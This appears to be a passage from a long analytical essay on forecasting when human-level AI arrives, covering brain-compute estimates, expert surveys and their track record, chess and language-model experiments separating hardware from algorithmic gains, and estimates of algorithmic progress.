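The brain estimates of Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom run from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and got the same range from the method he trusted most. He thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ is enough to do any task the brain can do, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than $10^{21}$ at under 10%.

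Carlsmith adds up the computation needed to model the signals between neurons. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses. He thinks a neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ signals cross synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for each signal. Much of the difference from the earlier figures comes from the rate of activity. Bostrom assumed 100 signals a second at every synapse, and Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations a second. With Carlsmith's rate, Kurzweil's estimate would be between $10^{13}$ and $10^{14}$ calculations a second.

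Carlsmith is much less sure about scaling up from a part of the brain. The retina does more than the edge and motion detection that Moravec assumed. For example, it can anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output use $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ operations per second, and scaling those up gives $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ for the brain. But these networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

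AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from $10^{12}$ to $10^{28}$ and describes some of them as not credible even at first sight. One of its own estimates, based on how fast signals travel around the brain's network instead of how much the brain calculates, is between $10^{16}$ and $3 \times 10^{17}$. The method is at least fairly independent of the others, and its result agrees best with Kurzweil's estimate and Bostrom's upper figure.

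Much of the spread comes from people estimating different things. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to copy a particular brain in software. Their figures were $10^{18}$ operations per second for a network of simple simulated neurons, $10^{22}$ for one that includes the cells' electrical behaviour, and $10^{25}$ for one that also tracks their chemistry. They projected that an ordinary computer costing $1 million would reach these speeds in 2042, 2068 and 2087. A forecaster predicting when a machine could do a person's work needs none of this detail, and using the highest figure instead of the lowest would make the predicted date 45 years later.

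Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs by looking at an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. An estimate based on the brain is likewise only an upper limit, so it doesn't show when hardware could first be good enough.

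## Expert surveys and collections of predictions

Kurzweil and Bostrom published their arithmetic, so readers can check each step, but survey respondents usually give only a year. Readers can't tell from an answer of 2060 whether the respondent thinks that human-level AI needs an enormous amount of computing or that nobody will have the right ideas before then.

### Sixty-seven computer scientists in 1972

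The oldest survey Muehlhauser found dates from 1972. The AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence how long it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom (2016) give this wording in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. Michie doesn't seem to have asked how sure they were.

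Those who expected human-level AI within 20 years were wrong by 1992. Those who chose 20 to 50 years had until 2022, the year before GPT-4, so they were also wrong, except under a very generous definition. The remaining 42% did better than Simon or Minsky, but possibly for bad reasons. They may have expected slow progress in computers or in programming, and their answers to Michie's question don't show which.

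### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied published predictions instead. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of them with a timescale. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single date for human-level AI. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance. If a forecaster gave a date only for a superintelligent or partly intelligent machine, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

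The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and amateurs (39%). Armstrong and Sotala found no visible difference between the two groups, and suspect that both arrive at their dates in much the same way. They think this is unsurprising, because experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts AI decades ahead can do that. They also found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

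The tendency to predict AI about twenty years ahead is hard to reconcile with forecasting from hardware. If someone fixes a compute requirement and follows a steady trend, the predicted date stays the same, so the wait shortens by a year every year. If the wait stays near twenty years, the date must keep moving later. But the collection pools predictions from different people over six decades, so it doesn't establish that any one of them kept moving the date.

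Armstrong and Sotala also point out that the 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had a similar spread of waiting times to the rest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a prediction made in 1990 for 2040 couldn't have failed by 2012, so the failed predictions were bound to have mostly shorter waiting times.

Muehlhauser is also wary of the collection because of who made the forecasts. He sorted 65 forecasts by individuals from a later version of it and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of futurists from 1990s mailing lists, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. (His counts for these groups, 5, 18 and 23, fit that percentage, but his count of 29 for everyone else brings the total to 75, so it is probably a slip for 19.) One of the futurists had co-founded MIRI, whose contractors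 did the searching, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Contractors who knew more machine-learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

For 1971 to 1992, the collection has only three forecasts of human-level AI, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computer power until it matched an estimate of the brain's. Anyone who uses the collection to compare optimism in the 1960s and the 1980s is therefore comparing guesses about programming with calculations about hardware.

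### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has run three large surveys of people who publish at the main machine-learning conferences. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching this point. The others gave the probability of reaching it within fixed numbers of years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

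| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The last column comes from a separate group of respondents, who said when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are about seventy years apart or more in every survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, can't explain the gap. Answers also depend on whether the question asks for years or probabilities. In 2023, one version gave a 50% chance in 17 years and the other a 50% chance in 34, though respondents who gave the later dates need not have held different beliefs about computers. If effective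 compute grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, as in the invented forecast at the start, an error of 17 years is equivalent to an error in the compute requirement of a factor of more than 100,000.

Forecasts differed even more by where respondents had studied. In 2016, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those with degrees from North America expected it in 74, although both groups could look up the same chip prices. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference.

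The average date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed researchers in 2019 using a somewhat different definition and got 2060. They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, whose date had moved from 2062 to 2076. The average date then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

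The jump could have happened even if researchers thought the problem was as hard as ever, because the same year also showed them that companies would spend far more on computing than before. Whatever the reason for the jump, the forecasts for particular tasks suggest that respondents hadn't thought it through in much detail. The forecast dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had moved later.

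### Half as much of everything

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) includes a set of questions that comes close to asking about hardware and difficulty separately. Respondents estimated how much less AI would have advanced over the past decade with half as many researchers, half as much work on training data, half as much funding, or half as much progress in algorithms. The hardware question told them that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years and asked them to suppose it had fallen by a factor of 5 instead. Each person answered three of the five questions. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the set.

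| Change imagined | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researchers | 30% | 25% |
| Cost of computing falls 5-fold, not 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Half the work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

Hardware came first in 2022 and tied with algorithms in 2016. That looks like a split, but the numbers don't work as one. A fall by a factor of 20 is 1.3 orders of magnitude and a fall by a factor of 5 is 0.7, so the imagined change removes

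$$1 - \frac{\log_{10} 5}{\log_{10} 20} \approx 46\%$$

of the improvement. Suppose that cheaper hardware had caused all the progress in AI, and that every order of magnitude had contributed equally. The correct answer would then be 46%, and the median respondent gave more than that both times. Now suppose that algorithms had caused all of it. Half the progress in algorithms would mean half the progress in AI, which is exactly the median answer. Taken literally, hardware and algorithms were each responsible for everything.

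Both answers can be right if hardware and algorithms depend on each other. With slower computers, researchers would also have found fewer good algorithms, as Moravec had said about his cart. In that case, progress can't be divided into separate shares for hardware and algorithms. A simpler explanation is that many people wrote down a round number. The hardware question gave 75% as an example answer for anyone who thinks progress is proportional to computing per dollar, and 20% for anyone who thinks the effect is small.

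The 2023 results have the same weakness. Grace and colleagues report that respondents again thought slower hardware progress would have reduced AI progress the most, while fewer researchers or slower algorithmic progress would have reduced it the least. They took the fairly even spread of answers as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of AI. But they also found suspiciously many answers of 0% and 100%, and concluded that some respondents had misunderstood the question. The journal version repeats this warning and seems right to drop the remark about cheap computing.

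The hardware question also leaves out most of the growth in compute, because it covers the price of computing but not how much people buy. Hernandez and Brown's figures for the largest AI experiments imply that hardware and spending together increased compute 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. At the rate in the AI Impacts question, falling prices contributed a factor of about six. The funding question doesn't isolate spending on compute either, because it halves a laboratory's whole budget, including salaries. So even a respondent with perfect knowledge could not have used these questions to say how much of AI's progress came from bigger training runs.

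### How far each subfield had come

Around 2012, Robin Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how much of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years. Most said 5 to 10%. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries, far longer than researchers estimate when asked for a date.

This estimate of difficulty depends on hardware, though it doesn't mention any. A researcher's knowledge of a subfield over two decades ought to be a better basis for judgement than a feeling about 2060, but the pace of progress in those decades depended on the computers available at the time. Dividing the remaining distance by the past pace assumes that compute will keep growing as it did before, and from 2012 onwards it grew much faster.

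AI Impacts adopted the method. It recorded how long each respondent had worked in a subfield and what share of the distance to human-level performance the subfield had covered in that time, then extrapolated at the same rate. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 this put the median subfield 19 years from human level, compared with 24 years when they asked respondents directly about all tasks. They think 19 years is, if anything, too long, because 60% of respondents had seen progress speed up during their careers.

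Answers to the same question fell from centuries to 19 years in about a decade. Some of the change may come from who answered. Hanson wanted people with twenty years' experience, while the median respondent in 2023 had worked in the area for five years, all during the boom. Even so, estimates that can fall by a factor of ten or more in a decade were mostly measuring something other than difficulty.

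### Forecasts that have come due

Grace and colleagues also asked experts in 2016 when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, and several of the predicted dates have passed or have already proved far too late.

| Task | 50% chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Missed |
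| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 |
| Assemble any Lego set with an ordinary robot | 2024 | Missed |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | GPT-4 could by 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper in 2025 |

The researchers were too hopeful about robots, about right on poker, a few years late on code and essays, and a quarter of a century late on competition mathematics. (The best human score on that Putnam paper was 90.)

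Research mathematics was an even bigger surprise. In 2023, after GPT-4's release, respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Williams reported that Alpöge, working with Claude, proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The proof doesn't strictly meet the survey question, which required a solution without further human input, but the forecast of 2050 now looks far too late.

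Forecasts for a single year have done much better. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and drew 421 usable responses. Most of the respondents had some experience in AI, generally five years or less, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

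| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

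While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-Bench score to 71.7%, so later respondents had a smaller increase left to predict. Still, the median forecast was close on most of the tests. It was least accurate on revenue, which many respondents assumed would double or triple but which rose almost fivefold. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so accuracy on one-year forecasts is little help in judging whose long-range date to believe.

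The Forecasting Research Institute began a series of expert surveys in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) covers the first three rounds, which were about general AI progress, scientific discovery, and AI's adoption and social effects. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. These explanations are the most useful part because respondents could use them to state their assumptions about computing.

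The middle half of the experts put the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at between 30% and 81%, and the most doubtful tenth put it at about 10%. Many of the more confident experts cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Relying on this remark is reasonable, but it doesn't involve estimating compute or difficulty.

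Survey results are also easy to misstate, as happened with one of the panel's forecasts. Members estimated what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI, and the average answer was 23%. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute's report first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

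### Too much difficulty or too little money

Researchers in 2016 may have forecast 2050 for AI success on the Putnam contest because they greatly overestimated its difficulty. Or they may have judged the difficulty well but failed to foresee how much companies would spend on compute. Under the rule given at the beginning, we can tell little from the date alone about which estimate was wrong.

Suppose a respondent answered 34 years and expected algorithms to improve by 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, the estimate cited earlier, and the supply of computing power to grow by 0.13, only as fast as prices fall in the AI Impacts question. Over 34 years, those rates would close a gap of about 21 orders of magnitude in effective compute. Supply has actually grown by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year since 2020. If it had grown at that rate from 2016, the gap would have closed in about 18 years,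 but AI needed fewer than 10 years. Unforeseen spending would then account for about 16 years of the respondent's error, and overestimating the difficulty would account for the other 8.

The other respondent expects the same fall in prices and no progress in algorithms. This person's gap is only 4.4 orders of magnitude, which the actual growth in effective compute would have closed in under four years, by 2020. AI took longer, so this respondent underrated the difficulty but still gave a date 24 years too late.

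The pattern across tasks is more informative. Researchers' forecasts were too early for laundry and Lego, so they did not simply overestimate the difficulty of every task. The errors were largest in mathematics, where developers could use large amounts of compute and check the answers automatically. That fits unforeseen spending fairly well. It also fits the old mistake of assuming that tasks people find hard, such as Putnam problems, must be hard for a machine, and that tasks a shop assistant does without thinking must be easy.

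The forecasts for 2025 also suggest that spending was the estimate that was wrong. Those respondents were unusually optimistic about AI and fairly accurate about what it would be able to do, but they expected only half the actual revenue. Revenue helps pay for compute but isn't a measure of spending on it, and one group's error about one year can't show what a different group was thinking in 2016.

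A survey could settle much of this by asking for more than the date. Respondents could say how large they expect the biggest training run to be in 2035, how large it would have to be for the task with today's methods, and when they would expect the result if spending stopped growing. It is too late to add these questions to the old surveys, but an experiment could provide some of the missing evidence. Someone could train a system for the Putnam contest with present methods and only as much compute as a 2016 budget would buy at today's prices. If it did as well as the best students, most of the 24 years would come from misjudging the difficulty. If it did badly, but a much larger budget fixed that, the researchers of 2016 mainly failed to foresee the spending.

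## Experiments and statistics that separate hardware from algorithms

People have already run simpler versions of the experiment proposed for the Putnam contest. They take an old task, change only the computer or only the program, and measure the difference. Chess suits this well because programs from different decades can play one another, and Elo ratings put the results on a single scale.

### Chess engines on old and new computers

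Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how slow a computer running a modern chess engine could be and still match a world champion. He had Stockfish 8, from 2016, play 10,000 games against slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older engines. It reached Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 MIPS. A 100 MHz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994, runs at 70 MIPS, so with the right program a desktop could have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did.

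A year later Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used Stockfish's measured speed on old processors instead of converting from MIPS, and moved the date to 1997. Desktop engines actually reached that level around 2006, so better programs were worth roughly ten years of hardware. Some of his ratings for Stockfish 8:

| Positions examined per move | Rating |
|---|---|
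| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Halving the computing costs 14 points at the top of this range and 335 at the bottom.

The date may be even earlier than 1997. By these ratings, matching Kasparov takes about 80,000 positions per move. Hippke gives 6,200 positions a second for a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995, so that machine would need about 13 seconds per move, and championship games allow about three minutes. The exact year is uncertain because the ratings come from games between engines and Hippke didn't limit the memory to what old machines had.

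Hippke also tried the reverse in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), running Rebel 6 on a modern computer against a modern Stockfish. Rebel 6 came from a family of engines that were among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s. It lost all 1,000 games, which shows that it is weaker but not by how much. Comparing two versions of Stockfish gave a usable number: the 2013 version needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as the 2021 version, while good desktop processors had become about eight times faster. Software therefore contributed 1.5 orders of magnitude and hardware contributed 0.9, so hardware supplied a little over a third of the total. Measured in rating points, it supplied 30 to 50%.

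These experiments were partly prompted by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had offered up to $10,000 for them. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) suspected that much of what looks like better software is software adapted to bigger machines. He proposed measuring how little computing power a new engine needs to beat an old one, and how much an old engine needs to match a new one. If the two numbers are far apart, adaptation is a large part of the progress.

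Christiano judged from Hippke's graphs that modern software would have let a team win the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computing, while hardware had improved far more than a thousandfold. Hardware therefore contributed much more than software at the 1995 level of play, but software contributed more at the 2015 level, because old engines hardly reach that level on any computer.

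Engines that use large neural networks make the comparison harder still. One reply to Christiano points out that the Go program KataGo plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while looking at one continuation per move, which older programs couldn't match on a large cluster. But someone first had to train KataGo's network on modern hardware. A program like that brings a great deal of past computing with it, and a test on an old machine would credit all of it to software. (Stockfish 8 has no neural network, so Hippke's results avoid this problem.)

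Another reply objects to the choice of chess. People can study forty years of chess engines because the engines improved slowly, through many small tricks rather than one decisive breakthrough. The objection is fair, and it's a reason not to apply the chess figures to language models.

### Digits from 1989 and GPT-2 for $73

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. Training took three days on a workstation. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on his laptop in roughly 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster. He then added modern methods one at a time and counted the mistakes on 2,007 test digits.

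| Version | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| LeCun's original | 102 |
| Karpathy's rebuild, with similar digits | 82 |
| Modern way of scoring errors in training | 87 |
| Also a modern optimizer, the rule for adjusting the network | 72 |
| Also training on slightly shifted copies of the images | 43 |
| Also dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) and simpler artificial neurons | 32 |
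| Also seven times as many training images | 24 |

Thirty-three years of better methods removed about 60% of the mistakes without a larger network or more images. But the version with 32 mistakes needs almost four times as much training as the rebuild, which would have taken nearly 12 days in 1989. Karpathy ran out of easy improvements and concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to get further. The experiment separates hardware from methods cleanly, but it measures hardware by speed and methods by the number of mistakes, so the two gains can't be added.

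The falling cost of a GPT-2-level language model puts everything into one unit, dollars. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000. By early 2026 Karpathy's nanochat, a compact training program, matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. That is a factor of about 600 in seven years. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guessed how it might divide:

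| Source | Factor | Share of the orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Tuning the program to the hardware | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better training text | 8 | 33% |

The total improvement from GPT-2 to nanochat is well documented, but it is unclear how much came from hardware, algorithms or data. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat is trained on educational pages that people selected much more carefully. This difference plausibly matters a lot on tests of knowledge. Someone could check by training nanochat on GPT-2's text.

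### Measured rates of algorithmic progress

In 2013 Katja Grace, who later led the AI Impacts surveys, made one of the first broad comparisons of gains from algorithms and gains from hardware. She covered six areas: Boolean satisfiability (a standard type of logic puzzle), board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar planning problems, and machine learning. The data were noisy, but gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, which would mean algorithms accounted for a third to a half of all progress.

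Thompson and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, and attributed 49 to 94% of the improvement to computing power. This range overlaps with Grace's. They also found that steady improvement takes exponentially more computing power. But computers and programs improved over the same years, so a statistical analysis can easily attribute gains from one to the other.

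Later researchers measured how quickly the compute requirement for a fixed result falls. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold reduction for AlexNet-level image recognition, from 2012 to 2019, means that the requirement halved every 16 months. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for language models drew on 231 models and put the halving time at about eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. Its figure for the whole period from 2012 to 2023 was 22,000-fold. (The two don't quite match, since halving every eight months for eleven years would give more than 90,000.)

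Newer estimates are higher on average and even less certain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They estimated how much extra compute raises capability from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the training method stayed the same and only the size changed. They attributed any further improvement to algorithmic progress. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year. Using only the oldest Llama family gives a factor of 5, the next gives 4 and the newest gives 20. The full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

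Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls, with error bars that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The range is wide partly because very few models have both known training compute and comparable scores. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that pair gives a reduction of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million-fold, a year. The article's guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance of it being between 2-fold and 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2-fold to 6-fold.

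Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, prefers to measure the compute needed to run models. He estimates that the compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions falls 3.2-fold a year, based on the prices of models with public weights after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Pooling this with three estimates for training gives 2.5-fold a year.

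| Estimate | What it measures | Reduction per year | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 0.23 |
| Epoch AI's 2024 estimate | Training, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 0.45 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, many tests combined | 6-fold (1 to 50) | 0.8 |
| Tadepalli | Running, science questions | 3.2-fold | 0.5 |
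| Epoch AI's latest guess | All training of language models | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 1.0 |

If the supply of computing power grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude closes in about six and a half years at the lowest central estimate of algorithmic progress given here, and in three and a half at the highest. The difference would be far larger for a forecaster who expected supply to grow slowly.

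### How much of it is data

Most of these rates count everything except compute as algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, calls this name misleading because much of the improvement comes from better training data. Developers once used raw web pages, but now they filter pages carefully, pay experts to write examples, and generate text with other models.

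Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of 12, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

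Multiplying the two savings gives 44-fold, but when Patel and Han changed both together, they measured 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years. Compute savings can overlap, so the product of separate savings may be much too high. Their runs used at most $10^{19}$ operations, and they suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, an effect that tests on small models can't measure.

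Distillation, one way of improving training data, makes hardware gains look like software gains. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. This appears to be a thirtyfold gain in efficiency only because the calculation omits the compute used to train the larger model. Some of the studies exclude distilled models for this reason and still find fast progress.

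### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Forecasters calculate effective compute by multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses this method to estimate that effective compute grows about 10-fold a year. The method assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the most important improvement of the past decade doesn't behave like that. They first removed modern features from a small language model one at a time to measure how much compute each had saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the change of architecture, saved 7.9-fold when combined, although multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold. Generous allowances for improvements they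 couldn't test brought the total to about 76-fold. Epoch AI's estimate of 22,000-fold is about 290 times larger.

They then compared how LSTMs and Transformers improve as training runs grow. LSTMs, the standard networks for language before 2017, read a text one piece at a time, while Transformers, which replaced them, process all the pieces in parallel. The Transformer's advantage kept growing with compute. Extrapolating to the typical large run of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to an early form of the Transformer cut the compute needed 352-fold. A 2022 correction to the balance between model size and amount of text cut it another 3.7-fold, and all the other improvements together cut it 2.6-fold. The combined reduction is roughly 3,400-fold, much closer to Epoch AI's figure. The first two changes account for 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude.

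The weak point is the extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters across four or five orders of magnitude of compute. A small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the estimate of 352 considerably. The estimate also assumes that nobody could have found a much better way to scale up LSTMs, though few people have tried to since 2017.

Within the range of the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows enough with training compute to undermine any split between hardware and algorithms. According to Epoch AI's account of the curves, a Transformer trained with $10^{15}$ operations does as well as an LSTM trained with 6.3 times as many, and at $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations the factor is 26.

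Suppose a laboratory starts with an LSTM trained on $10^{15}$ operations and ends with a Transformer trained on $3 \times 10^{16}$. To match the final model, an LSTM would need $26 \times 3 \times 10^{16} = 7.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, so effective compute has grown 780-fold. The laboratory could have got there in either order:

| Order of changes | Credited to the larger run | Credited to the new architecture | Total |
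|---|---|---|---|
| Larger run first, then the Transformer | 30 | 26 | 780 |
| Transformer first, then the larger run | 124 | 6.3 | 780 |

If the larger run is counted first, it multiplies effective compute by 30, and switching to the Transformer then multiplies it by another 26. If the Transformer is counted first, it contributes a factor of only 6.3 on the small run. The larger run then accounts for the remaining factor of $780 / 6.3 \approx 124$, although it still uses only 30 times as many operations. In orders of magnitude, hardware's share of the same progress is 51% in the first case and 72% in the second. Both figures are valid, and averaging them to get 62% would be a matter of convention.

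Byrnes describes a hypothetical in which everyone switched to Transformers in 2018 and then had no new ideas until 2025, but kept making their training runs larger. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow with the size of the runs. If it grew tenfold, Epoch AI's 2024 method would measure a further tenfold of algorithmic progress over those years, even though the algorithms hadn't changed.

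The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues take a series of increasingly large Transformers that share a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year, but they are twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at every size, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. Algorithmic gains over the decade were also much smaller for people with little computing power. At $10^{16}$ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over ten years.

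### Selection bias and double counting

Experiments can hold the algorithm fixed while they change the compute. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate had to rely on models that laboratories had already built, and laboratories don't choose their compute at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains the problem with a simplified version of Epoch AI's equation:

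$$\ln L = \text{constant} - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}} Y - \beta \epsilon$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, $D$ is the amount of training text, and $Y$ is the year. The rate of progress is $\beta_{\text{year}} / \beta$. $\epsilon$ is how much better a laboratory's methods are than the norm for that year. Nobody outside the laboratories can observe $\epsilon$, so the estimate leaves it out.

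If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most text, the fitted equation misattributes the effect of their methods to the text. This makes the estimate of $\beta$ too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. If good methods let a laboratory use less text, $\beta$ comes out too low and the rate too high. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between quality of methods and amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

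Some evidence suggests that the rate of algorithmic progress has been overestimated. Estimates of $\beta$ were about 0.37 in experiments with fixed algorithms but about 0.04 in Epoch AI's data. If selection bias explains the whole difference, the true logarithmic rate is nine times lower, and progress falls from 2.8-fold a year to about 12% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and Epoch AI's researchers had attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data.

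A rate of 12% is hard to reconcile with other evidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, scores much higher than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test with the same amount of training compute, and Epoch AI calculates that this implies a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. In Byrnes's cautious split for GPT-2, algorithms and data account for a factor of 40 over seven years, or about 70% a year. So selection bias is probably more a reason to widen the uncertainty around Epoch AI's rate than to divide that rate by nine.

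Byrnes instead objects that similar headline rates measure different things. Epoch AI's eight-month halving applies to training, and he thinks it mostly reflects the growing advantage of Transformers. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, but his figure also seems to include tuning programs to particular chips. Byrnes accepts that running compute falls threefold a year, but attributes this mainly to distillation. He thinks improvements to the learning algorithm itself, apart from the Transformer and the 2022 correction, add up to less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

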